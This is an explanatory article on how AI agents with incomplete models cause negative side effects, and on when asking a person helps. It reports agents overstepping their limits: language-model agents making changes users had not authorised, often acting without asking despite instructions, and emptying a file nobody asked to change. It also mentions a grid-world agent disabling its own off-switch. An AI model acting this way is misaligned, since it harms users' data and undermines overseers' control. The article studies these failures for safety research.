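# Side effects from incomplete models, and how AI agents can ask for help

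## Side effects, incomplete models and questions

An AI agent is a program or robot that chooses its own actions to reach a goal. A side effect is a change the agent causes beyond what its task requires. The survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that yields to pedestrians and obeys the traffic rules but does not slow down for puddles. The car gets its passenger there on time but soaks someone on the pavement. A side effect is negative when people mind it, but many are harmless. For example, a robot that cleans a kitchen also changes its own position and runs down its battery, which people don't mind.

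The car soaks people because its model is incomplete. A model is whatever the agent uses to predict the results of its actions and judge how good those results are. It is incomplete when it lacks facts about the world, or about people's preferences, that are relevant to the agent's actions. The car's model includes travel time but not the harm of splashing pedestrians, so it rates driving fast through the puddle as the best plan. Outside closed settings such as board games, every model is incomplete to some degree. Planning more carefully with the same model does not supply the missing facts, but the agent can often get them by asking a person.

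Researchers define the term slightly differently. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) counts as a side effect any real-world change, good or bad, that results from carrying out a plan and that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) define negative side effects more narrowly, as effects that are both undesired and "unmodeled". Read strictly, the narrow definition excludes cases where an agent correctly predicts a change but doesn't know that somebody minds it. Those cases matter a great deal for asking questions, so the broad definition is more useful here.

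### A robot, a switch and a carpet

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a robot in a small simulated house. Its user wants it to turn off a switch as quickly as is safe. The shortest path crosses a clean carpet, which the robot would dirty. The paths round the carpet take longer and have other problems, such as a closed door or boxes that might hold something fragile. The robot can predict all of these changes but does not know which ones the user would mind. A version of the example with only two routes, across the carpet or round it, is enough to introduce most of the field's vocabulary.

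A feature is one describable aspect of the world, such as the robot's location or whether the carpet is clean. A state is the full list of feature values at one moment. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, such as "cross the carpet, then flip the switch." A reward is a number given for taking an action in a state. If the robot loses one point for each step, the policy with the highest total reward is the fastest.

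A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a transition function *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) that gives the probability of reaching state *s′* by taking action *a* in state *s*, a reward function *r*(*s*, *a*), a starting state *s*₀, and a discount factor *γ* that can make later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The value of a policy is the total reward the robot can expect from following it from *s*₀.

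Zhang and colleagues give their robot the whole MDP and withhold only the user's wishes. To the robot, each feature is then free, locked or unknown. It may change free features, such as its own location, but must never change locked ones. It has not been told whether it may change unknown ones, such as the carpet. The robot treats an unknown feature as locked until the user permits the change, so it takes the detour. This is safe but may be needlessly slow, and in some houses every route changes at least one unknown feature.

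Regret measures what a choice costs when the agent chooses without knowing something. In the notation of *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making* (2017), the regret of a policy *π* when the true situation is *k* is *U*\*(*k*) − *U*^π(*k*): the value of the best policy for that situation minus the value of the policy the agent follows. Suppose that crossing the carpet takes 4 steps and the detour 10, and that a dirty carpet costs a user who minds it another 20 points. (The numbers are invented.)

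| Policy | Regret if the user does not mind | Regret if the user minds | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the carpet | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Take the detour | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The minimax-regret rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which here is the detour. If the penalty for dirt had been only 8 points, the largest regret from crossing would have been 2, and the robot would have crossed the carpet. Using the rule therefore still requires an estimate of how much the user might mind. In learning theory, regret is often measured against a mentor instead of the best policy. A mentor is a person or policy that shows the right action when asked.

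A query is a question the agent asks a person, or a request that the person show or take the next action. One honest answer to "may the carpet get dirty?" reduces the robot's regret to zero in both columns, apart from the burden of the interruption. But a real house has far more than one unknown feature, and Zhang and colleagues reject asking about all of them as "unbearably tedious". They let the robot ask one question about a few features that an algorithm selects.

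### Where the missing knowledge comes from

The carpet robot's model has an entry for what the robot does not know. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) calls this a known unknown, an uncertain aspect of the world about which the system can reason explicitly. An unknown unknown is something that matters but that the model does not represent even as a possibility. The 2022 article by Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein gives an example of an unknown unknown that otherwise closely resembles the carpet case. A robot pushes a box across a room as fast as it can. Its model covers everything that affects the time taken but nothing about what a box does to a rug. The robot dirties the rug, and it could not have asked about the dirt beforehand because nothing in its model represents dirt.

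In their survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues trace missing knowledge about side effects to three causes. The most basic is that nobody can list all the effects of an action in advance. AI researchers have long described this difficulty as two problems. The qualification problem is that nobody can list every condition that must hold for an action to work as expected. Dietterich's example is a car engine, which needs fuel, battery power and a tail pipe with no potato in it. The ramification problem is that nobody can list every consequence of an action, including indirect ones. Dietterich adds that a complete model would be undesirable even if someone could write it down. In machine learning, error tends to rise with model complexity and fall with the amount of training data, so a model of everything would need an enormous amount of data to predict anything well.

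Another cause is that agents work in places unlike those where their makers tested them, which researchers call distributional shift. A robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea mistook the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor for dust and caught it. According to the survey, this fault was discovered only after people in Asia were using the machines. Testing in a simulator does not solve the problem, because designers also leave things out of the simulators they build.

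Preferences are the remaining cause, because they vary between people and cultures and are hard to put into a formula. In the model by Saisubramanian and colleagues, the probability of a negative side effect depends on the agent's path and the environment, and the penalty depends on both of these and on the user's tolerance. For example, one owner may not want the rug touched at all, while another would accept some dirt on it if keeping it clean made the robot ten times slower. Users could in principle specify these preferences, but Zhang and colleagues observe that they often lack the time, patience or foresight to do so, and may wrongly assume that the robot has common sense about cats and vases.

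An agent's model can lack facts or preferences, and filling one gap does not fill the other. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for agents that write software. It separates a "requirement gap" between what people want and what they have written down from a "model gap" between the assumed and the actual environment. (Its "model" covers only the factual half of the definition above.) In one of its cases, an agent had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves data and returns it on request. The agent made it six times faster by regenerating the test's predictable data on the fly instead of saving it. Nobody had written that a store must keep what its users put in, which was a requirement gap, and the test data were more predictable than real data, which was a model gap. More realistic test data would not have added the missing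 requirement. Similarly, a robot can learn exactly how dirty its wheels are and still not know whether the carpet matters to anyone.

### Seven properties of side effects

The survey sorts negative side effects by seven properties. The examples come from the survey, but it does not use the puddles and the gulls to illustrate exclusivity.

| Property | Range | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | Splashing pedestrians is a real nuisance but no reason to withdraw a car from service; failing to detect a construction worker's hand signals is safety-critical |
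| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Someone can repaint a marked wall; nobody can unbreak a vase |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | The car cannot avoid puddles if every road to the destination has them |
| Frequency | Common or rare | A robot that pushes boxes dirties the rug often if rug covers most of the floor |
| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | A robot that slips while pushing a box scratches the wall only some of the time |
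| Observability | Full, partial or none | A robot's sensors may or may not register the scratch |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or does not | A car that splashes people still arrives; a car that halts for gulls on the road does not |

Several of these properties affect when a question helps. If a change is irreversible, the agent has to ask before making it. Observability is easy to overrate, because an agent can detect a change without recognising it as harm. A robot can register the scratch on the wall, for example, and have no information that anyone objects to it. Avoidability is ambiguous, because researchers use "unavoidable" in at least three senses.

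A side effect's exclusivity, meaning whether it stops the agent from finishing its task, affects how soon anyone notices it. A side effect that stops the agent is easy to notice, but designers are much less likely to catch one beforehand if the agent can still finish. Most research on the subject deals with side effects that leave the task intact.

### Side effects without a wrong goal

An agent that causes negative side effects often has the wrong goal, but not always. An agent whose objective does not match human values has a value alignment problem, and the survey grants that such agents are more likely to cause negative side effects. But it also describes self-driving cars in Boston that stopped because gulls were standing in the road and would not move. The developers had programmed the cars not to run into obstacles, which is what any passenger would want. The cars lacked the information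 that they could edge forward, startle the birds and drive on, and the developers later added it. Users also accept some side effects once they understand that no available plan avoids them, and it would be odd to call the goal wrong in those cases too.

A stationary car is perhaps closer to a failed task than to a side effect. A clearer example from the survey is a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept going, smearing them around the house. Removing dirt was the right goal, but the machine had no information that this dirt would spread.

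Changing an agent's goal means rewriting its reward function, which can make the agent worse at its task or introduce new risks, so the designers have to test the whole system again. Adding a missing fact, or a penalty for one kind of damage, can leave the rest of the model unchanged.

### From the frame problem to present-day agents

The difficulty is older than the term. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem, which is how to state formally that an action leaves most of the world unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* illustrates it with typing the word "cat", a plan that works only if entering the "a" does not erase the "c". The encyclopedia dates the qualification problem to a 1986 paper in which McCarthy discussed the generalisation that turning the ignition key starts the car. It credits Finger with the first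 description of the ramification problem, in 1987. This work concerned correct prediction and hardly addressed whether anybody would mind the predicted changes.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) recast side effects as a safety problem and gave it its present name, "avoiding negative side effects". It is one of five research problems about accidents in the paper. They credit earlier informal discussion of "low impact agents" and cite the frame problem in a footnote. Their example is a robot that must move a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water in its path. A designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but nobody will think of everything in the room that the robot could damage. If the objective covers only the box, the agent has no reason to protect anything else, so it may do great damage for a tiny gain on its task.

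Amodei and colleagues disagree with the survey mostly about labels. They class side effects under wrong objective functions, but they have a separate class for agents with a correct objective and poor beliefs, which includes unsafe exploration and distributional shift. The Boston cars would fit in that second class.

They first suggested penalising change itself. But an agent penalised for every difference from the starting state will also resist changes that other people make. It works better to compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, although "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot holding a heavy box. The 2022 article also points out that penalties on change can punish welcome side effects along with unwelcome ones unless they take account of human preferences. The robot on its way to the switch would avoid the carpet even if the owner planned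 to throw it out tomorrow, which the robot could find out by asking.

Language-model agents now run into the same problem in ordinary office and programming work. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked an agent for a script that appends one text file to another and can be run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. The agent met that condition by emptying the source file, which the user had not asked it to change. Across 150 such programming tasks, leading agents did the job correctly 95% of the time on average, but did it without the harm being tested for only 37% of the time. The researchers had picked tasks on which weaker agents had already done harm, so the 37% figure doesn't estimate everyday risk, but it does show that checking only whether the result is correct can miss a lot of damage.

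*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models, since superseded, on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. The models made a change that the user had not authorised in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. Much of the problem came from ambiguous requests. When the request was clear, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. The test records only whether the user had given permission, so some of these changes may have done no harm. A typical ambiguous request was to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when Alice had sent two with that subject. The models acted without asking in 38.8% of the runs with ambiguous requests, although they had been instructed to ask a short question in such cases.

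## Why an agent with gaps in its model cannot avoid every side effect alone

The office agent that found two "Q3 Plan" emails from Alice could not have worked out which one to forward by reasoning longer, because neither the request nor the mailbox contained the answer. Many negative side effects happen because the agent lacks information in this way. Researchers have found several ways for agents to avoid some side effects without asking anyone, but each relies on another source of information, such as the state of a room or the reward function a designer wrote, and fails when that source doesn't contain what the agent needs.

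### Three meanings of "unavoidable"

Some side effects are unavoidable because every way of doing the task causes them. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) contrasts a robot that can cross a room without breaking a vase with one that has to break eggs to make an omelette. More information would not help the second robot avoid breaking eggs, so a person can only say whether the omelette is worth it. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that this trade-off is also hard to calculate when the task and the side effect are measured in different units, such as journey time and the number of pedestrians who get wet.

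In other cases, one way is harmless but the agent cannot tell which, as with the carpet robot and its two routes.

The agent may also be unable to represent the effect at all, as the robot that pushes a box cannot represent the dirt on the rug. This is common because an agent's description of the world often includes only the features that matter for its task.

The carpet robot can find out which way to go by asking a question. Before asking could help the box-pushing robot, someone would have to add dirt to its model, or the robot would have to notice that something was missing.

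### Two houses that look the same

The case of the carpet robot leads to a general argument. Suppose that crossing the carpet is worth 10 points if the user does not mind dirt and −90 if the user does, and that the detour is worth 4 in either case. (These numbers are invented too. The detour still costs six extra steps, but the penalty for dirt has gone up from 20 points to 100.) The argument has three premises:

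1. There are two possible houses, one with a user who minds and one with a user who does not, that give the robot exactly the same information before it has to choose.
2. The robot's choice depends only on its information, plus perhaps a random draw. It therefore behaves the same way, or with the same probabilities, in both houses.
3. No single behaviour is best in both houses.

Therefore, in at least one of the houses, the robot does worse than it could have done. This conclusion does not depend on computing power, so it also applies to a faster or more careful planner.

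| Behaviour | Regret if the user does not mind | Regret if the user minds | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cross | 0 | 94 | 94 |
| Always take the detour | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Cross 6% of the time | 5.64 | 5.64 | 5.64 |
| Ask first, at a cost of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The third row shows the best the robot can do without asking. If it crosses with probability *p*, its expected regret is 6(1 − *p*) in the house where nobody minds and 94*p* in the other. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at *p* = 0.06. More generally, if a needless detour wastes *g* points and a wrong crossing loses *L*, the lowest possible worst case is *gL*/(*g* + *L*), which approaches *g* as *L* grows. Choosing at random therefore gains very little here. Few owners would want a robot that dirties a carpet they care about on 6% of its trips to reduce its worst-case expected regret by a third of a point.

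If the robot asks and gets an honest answer, it scores 9 or 3 points, depending on the house, which is one point less than the best possible score in each.

The argument shows that the robot cannot be sure of avoiding both harm and needless delay, although it can always keep the carpet clean by taking the detour. If every route might do harm, the robot cannot reach the switch without risking harm. Suppose the detour goes through a closed door, and the user minds either dirt on the carpet or an open door, but not both. A robot that crosses the carpet with probability *p* does harm with probability *p* if the user minds dirt and 1 − *p* if the user minds the open door, and one of these is always at least a half. Without asking, the robot can be sure of doing no harm only if it leaves the switch alone.

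Giving the robot probabilities doesn't change this. If it estimates the chance that the user minds as *q*, crossing is worth 10 − 100*q* on average, so it should cross whenever *q* is below 6%. At *q* = 5% it crosses every time. That may well be the best policy on average, but if the estimate is accurate, the user minds the dirty carpet in one house in twenty.

The second premise is hard to deny, but the other two can fail. The first fails if the robot can find evidence that tells the houses apart, for example by looking around or watching the owner. The third fails if the robot can easily undo its mistakes. Even a serious mistake matters less if the robot makes it only once. A robot that crosses the carpet on its first day, gets told off and takes the detour for the next thousand days loses less than a tenth of a point per day on average. Most learning algorithms work by this kind of trial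 and error, which helps only if the robot has later chances to use what it learned.

### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses an example called "Heaven or Hell" to show the problem an agent faces without help. The agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which.

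Suppose each step in Heaven gives 1 point and each step in Hell gives 0. An agent that picks the first action with probability *p* has an expected regret after *T* steps of (1 − *p*)*T* if that action leads to Heaven and *pT* if it leads to Hell. Whatever *p* is, one of these is at least *T*/2, which is an average loss of at least half a point per step however long the agent runs. In the carpet example, by contrast, the loss from the first mistake was almost nothing when averaged over a thousand days. Avoiding unfamiliar actions does not help in general, because the untried action could be the one that leads to Heaven.

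Plaut and colleagues observe that most of learning theory gets its guarantees by assuming this problem away. Some results assume that the agent regularly returns to its starting point, or that it can get from any state to any other. Others measure regret only from the agent's current state, so an agent in Hell has no regret, because all its remaining actions are equally bad. A smaller group of results gives the agent the missing knowledge in advance, such as a list of the catastrophic actions or a policy known to be safe. Plaut and colleagues instead give the agent a mentor, and prove that under certain assumptions it can do nearly as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often.

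### Penalties for closing off options

An agent that does not know what people mind could still try to leave as many options open as possible. Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 method subtracts a penalty from the task reward at every step:

*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *β* · *d*(*s*ₜ₊₁; *s′*ₜ₊₁)

Here *s′* is a baseline, the state the world would otherwise be in, *d* measures how far the actual state departs from it, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty. To define *d*, they first define the reachability *R*(*x*; *y*) of state *y* from state *x*. It is the expected value of *γ*ᴺ, where *N* is the number of steps the best policy needs to get from *x* to *y*. With *γ* = 0.9, a state ten steps away scores 0.35, and a state the agent can never reach scores 0. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

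*d*(*s*ₜ; *s′*ₜ) = (1/|*S*|) Σₛ max(*R*(*s′*ₜ; *s*) − *R*(*s*ₜ; *s*), 0)

Averaging over all states makes the penalty depend on the size of the damage. An older penalty depended only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline, so it was the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. In a test on a small grid, an agent with the older penalty pushed a box into a corner, where nobody could get it out. An agent with the new penalty took a slightly longer path and pushed the box aside.

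The choice of baseline also causes problems. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a hungry customer from eating it. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, an agent tasked with rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may collect its reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that step, and simulate some steps ahead to catch delayed damage.

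In the carpet robot's house, suppose the robot cannot clean the carpet and half of all possible states have a clean one. If any number of steps counts as reachable (*γ* = 1), dirtying the carpet makes exactly those states unreachable, so *d* = 1/2 whether or not the user minds. If the penalty is applied once, the robot takes the detour in both houses when *β* is above 12 and crosses the carpet in both when *β* is below 12. Choosing *β* without asking the user therefore amounts to guessing whether they mind. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of *β* from 0.1 to 300 in their experiments and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. That is a reasonable way to compare penalties, but it means that some information about preferences came from the tuning.

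Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, count goals instead of states. They give the agent a set of extra reward functions, and for each one the agent learns *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*), the most reward it could still collect on that goal if it took action *a* now. An action's penalty is the total change it makes compared with doing nothing, written ∅:

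Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

The agent then maximises *R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* · Penalty(*s*, *a*)/Scale(*s*), where Scale(*s*) is the total it could collect across all the extra goals after doing nothing. Spilling paint in a factory, for instance, makes every goal that needs a clean floor harder to reach. The extra goals can be random, and as few as five were enough in one test. On five small grid problems, an agent with this penalty and a perfect model of the grid got the best outcome every time. An agent without the penalty failed three of them, pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person and disabling its own off-switch.

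The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes more able to pursue almost any goal. But, as Krakovna and colleagues remark, it hinders welcome changes more than a penalty on losses alone would.

The weight *λ* has the same role as *β*. In these tests an agent with *λ* above 1 never reached its goal. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering *λ* until the agent does something useful, which keeps it as cautious as the task allows. The carpet robot would then take the detour in both houses. But if the only way to the switch were across the carpet, lowering *λ* until the robot reached the switch would make it cross the carpet in both houses, including the one where the user would rather have left the switch on. Turner and colleagues describe a repeated process in which designers see a mistake and then supply the missing preference by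 fixing the reward function. The penalty is meant to keep the agent able to pursue the corrected goal.

### Rewards for keeping future tasks possible

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from a reason why side effects matter, which is that people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place. An agent that has broken the vase cannot later put flowers in it. Their method pays the agent a bonus for the tasks it could still do:

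*r*_aux(*s*) = *β* · *D*(*s*) · Σᵢ *F*(*i*) *V*ᵢ(*s*)

*F*(*i*) is the probability that the next task will be to reach goal state *i*. *V*ᵢ(*s*) is the expected value of *γ*ᴺ, where *N* is now the number of steps to that goal. *D*(*s*) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − *γ* before that.

On its own, this bonus gives the agent a reason to take food away from someone who is about to eat it, since a later task might involve the food. To prevent this, the method adds an imaginary second agent that starts from the state the world would be in if the real agent had followed a default policy, such as doing nothing. The real agent gets credit for a future task only once both agents have reached the goal, so *N* becomes the larger of their two step counts. If the person would have eaten the food under the default policy, the second agent can never reach a goal that involves it, so the real agent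 gains nothing by taking it. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to interfere when each action has only one possible result.

The 2020 paper also describes a flaw in comparing actions one step at a time, as the earlier method does. Suppose a robot has to open the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over and break a vase if the door stays open. Once the door is open, the vase would break even if the robot did nothing more, so the robot has no reason to close the door. Comparing with a world in which the robot never acted solves this problem, but that same comparison led the robot to put the vase back on the conveyor belt.

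In this method, preferences could enter through *F*, the probabilities of future tasks. But Krakovna and colleagues give every possible goal state the same probability, so until somebody corrects *F*, a future task that needs a clean carpet counts as much as one that needs a dirty carpet. They also set *β* to the highest value at which the agent still completes its task, which again makes the robot as cautious as possible in both houses.

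All three methods need a state description that includes the thing at risk. For the box-pushing robot, a room with a clean rug and a room with a dirty one are the same state, so none of these formulas registers a change. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) objects that such measures work mainly in simple settings like grid worlds, because more advanced agents operate in places they cannot fully observe. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) goes some way towards more complex settings. It replaces the *Q* values in Turner and colleagues' penalty with any scoring function and adjusts *λ* while the agent runs, with a guarantee on how often violations occur. But adjusting *λ* requires some signal of what counts as a violation, and the size of a change does not provide one.

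### Preferences that the room reveals

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) challenges the first premise of the two-houses argument. People have usually lived in a place for some time before a robot arrives and have arranged it to suit themselves. If Alice has been walking around a room with a vase in the middle and the vase is still intact, she probably wants it intact.

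Their algorithm considers every path Alice could have taken over the last *T* steps that ends in the state *s*₀ that the robot finds. For a candidate set of preferences *θ*, it adds up the probabilities of these paths, on the assumption that Alice usually picks better actions over worse ones:

*p*(*s*₀ | *θ*) = Σ *p*(path | *θ*)

It then adjusts *θ* to maximize this sum, and the robot acts on a weighted combination of the inferred preferences and its stated task.

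Inferring what a person wants can let a robot do things that a penalty on change cannot. In one test, a toy train was running and one of two batteries had already been used. The robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to keep running, so it put in the other battery, although its stated task was only to reach a door. The penalty methods that Shah and colleagues compared could not do this because they treated using up a battery as a side effect to avoid.

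A robot cannot infer what Alice wants from a room that would look the same whatever she wanted. When she had no reason to go near a vase, the fact that it was intact was no evidence of her wishes, and a robot that knew where she had started walked into it. A robot that did not know where she had started avoided the vase, because some of the paths it thought she might have taken led past it. Shah and colleagues make the same point about carpets. Alice can walk over a carpet without leaving a trace, so the room hardly shows whether she likes doing so. A carpet that can get dirty is more informative, because if it is still clean after years of muddy shoes, somebody probably cares about it. If it arrived yesterday, its cleanliness is not evidence of that.

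The algorithm also needs to know how the world works, which features matter and roughly how long Alice has been there. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) reduced these requirements by learning the features and the backward simulation from data, and they reproduced a skill in a physics simulator from a single state. This makes the method practical in more places, but it still can't determine which preferences Alice has when the state of the room fits two sets of them. When the inferred preferences conflict with the stated task, Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot should perhaps tell Alice about the conflict and ask her what to do.

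### Treating the stated reward as evidence

A designer's reward function also contains information about situations the designer did not think of, if the agent knows which situations the designer did have in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about the true one. They assume that a designer tends to write reward functions that produce good behaviour in the training environment. If *w* stands for the true weights on each feature and *w̃* for the written ones, then

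*P*(*w* | *w̃*) ∝ exp(*β* *w* · *φ̃*) / *Z*(*w*) × *P*(*w*)

where *φ̃* is the average mix of features the robot encounters when it follows the written reward in training, *β* now measures how good the designer is at writing rewards, and *Z* is a normalising term. Two sets of weights that lead to the same behaviour in training come out equally likely, unless there was already a reason to prefer one of them.

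They tested this on grid maps. The designer wrote a reward for reaching a target, with a preference for dirt paths over grass, and forgot that lava existed. The training map had none, while the test maps were 5% lava. Every possible weight on lava fits the training map equally well, so the robot cannot trust any of them. It then plans for the worst case by choosing the path *ξ* that does best under the least favourable weights in a sample:

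*ξ*\* = argmax over *ξ* of min over *w* of *w* · *φ*(*ξ*)

The robot mostly kept off the lava, while a robot that took the written reward literally often drove into it. In a harder version, the robot had no category for lava, only 50 raw sensor readings per square, but it still avoided lava more often than the literal robot. So this method can help an agent avoid some side effects it cannot represent, provided they look unusual. The method did less well when the designer's reward relied on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label a square of lava as a target.

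Planning for the worst case also needs a reference point, because whether a path counts as bad depends on what the robot compares it with. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that different reference points led to clearly different results. The more basic problem is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including good things, such as the giant pot of gold they mention. The researchers expect follow-up queries to the designer to be the key to handling wrong objectives. If no carpet appeared in training, this robot would take the detour in both houses, like the robots with a strong penalty. Unlike them, it would also have a record of which weights it was unsure about, and could use that to decide what to ask.

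### Doing nothing when unsure

An unsure agent can do worse by stopping than by acting. In the carpet robot's house, if leaving the switch alone is worth 0, stopping has a regret of 10 when the user does not mind dirt and 4 when the user does, so its largest regret is 10, compared with 6 for the detour. Stopping may well be right when every route is suspect and the possible harm is severe, and Zhang and colleagues' robot has some of this caution because it treats unknown features as forbidden. But an agent that stops whenever it is unsure will stop very often in an ordinary house.

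Stopping can also cause harm. Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper gives the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at almost any moment would cause a crash. They suggest "following the road" as a better default, but this is hard to define without knowing the task. Stopping when unsure also doesn't help an agent that doesn't know its model is missing something. The box-pushing robot is not unsure about the rug, so it would keep going.

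A milder version is to let the agent act but limit what it can do. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) analyses this in terms of how many bits of information the reward function carries about the true reward. Unless that number is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the reward function causes a catastrophe, and would do better to ignore that function. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough, a modest number of bits lets it improve on the present situation. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so on this analysis a few questions would not make an unlimited maximiser safe, but they could greatly help a robot that can only clean and flip switches.

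### Learning from behaviour instead of asking

An agent could also watch people to work out what they want, but people make mistakes and have habits, so their behaviour reflects both what they want and how they pursue it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the resulting policy *π* = *p*(*R*).

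The paper's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, which is to choose the planner that outputs the policy whatever the reward is. Suppose an owner always walks round the carpet. The owner may dislike dirt, may want a dirty carpet but be very bad at getting one, or may have no preference and walk that way out of habit. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the policy perfectly. The paper also carries over an earlier worst-case result. Whatever policy an agent follows, there is some reward function that it cannot rule out and under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

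Choosing the simplest explanation of the owner's behaviour cannot even establish whether the owner likes or dislikes dirt. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward, and argue that the simplest pairs include absurd ones, such as a person with no preferences whose planner happens to produce exactly the observed behaviour. Any sensible pair (*p*, *R*) also has a mirror image (−*p*, −*R*), which takes hardly any more code and describes a person who wants the opposite and always fails to get it. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language and nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable.

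The result is weaker in practice than it sounds because, as Armstrong and Mindermann say, a learner can escape it by making assumptions about how people pursue their goals. People evidently share many such assumptions, since they often agree on when someone is being irrational. Shah and colleagues assume, for example, that Alice usually picks the better action. Asking needs an assumption too, because an answer is also behaviour, and "Please keep off the carpet" is evidence of what the owner wants only if the owner means it. But that assumption is much easier to accept than a complete theory of why somebody walks the way they do, and the robot can ask about the one fact its decision depends on.

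### What language models already know

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people like and dislike, so they start with far fewer gaps than a robot that knows only its distance from a switch. A current model already knows, for example, that people don't want their vases broken. Some requests that look ambiguous are also clear enough to a sensible reader. *Task Success Is Not Enough* reports that people who checked 13 of its ambiguous tasks agreed that 10 needed a clarifying question. But a model can't work out from general knowledge which of Alice's two emails this user means.

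An agent also cannot determine alone how much its user would give up to avoid a harm. In *HarvestBench* (2026), a test of this trade-off, an agent can avoid killing animals only by using extra fuel, and its instructions never mention the animals. The agent may know that many people would want it to spare the animals, but not how much extra fuel its user would use to save them.

Using a second AI model to check the first seems unreliable so far. *AgentHorizon* (2026) had ten AI judges, most since superseded, classify the mistakes that agents made in long computer tasks. The best judge correctly labelled 24.1% of 232 bad side effects, compared with 77.7% of critical mistakes. Two judges labelled none of the side effects correctly. Judges got no credit for noticing a problem but labelling it as the wrong kind of mistake, so these figures may understate how much of the damage they noticed.

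*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a side-effect penalty on language-model agents that could do each other favours, some of which risked harming an absent team. The penalty cut the share of these risky favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. But the agents also granted fewer favours overall (70.5% instead of 77.5%), and the agents that had asked for help succeeded less often by the same amount. The researchers also gave agents automatic reports of the errors that their earlier changes had caused elsewhere. The results suggest that agents with this information could keep granting favours and find safer ways to do so. However, these reports arrive only after something has broken, which is too late if the damage is irreversible.

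## Working out whether a question is worth asking

The carpet robot can avoid both the dirt and the needless detour by asking first, but every question takes up somebody's time. A question is worth asking only if the answer might change what the robot does, and if the average benefit of that change outweighs the interruption. Decision theorists call this average benefit the value of information.

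### When the carpet question pays

Let *p* be the probability that the user does not mind dirt. As before, crossing the carpet is worth 10 points if the user does not mind and −90 if the user does, and the detour is worth 4 in either case. A question costs *c* points, and the user answers honestly. The robot's three options are then worth, on average:

- crossing: 10*p* − 90(1 − *p*)
- taking the detour: 4
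- asking: 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*) − *c*

The last line holds because a robot that asks crosses if the user says dirt is fine and takes the detour otherwise. Subtracting each of the other lines from the last line shows that asking beats the detour by 6*p* − *c* and beats crossing by 94(1 − *p*) − *c*. Asking is therefore the best option when *c* is below both 6*p* and 94(1 − *p*).

| Chance that dirt is fine | Cross | Detour | Ask, at a cost of 1 | Best option |
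|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −80 | 4 | 3.6 | Detour |
| 50% | −40 | 4 | 6 | Ask |
| 94% | 4 | 4 | 8.64 | Ask |
| 98% | 8 | 4 | 8.88 | Ask |
| 99.5% | 9.5 | 4 | 8.97 | Cross |

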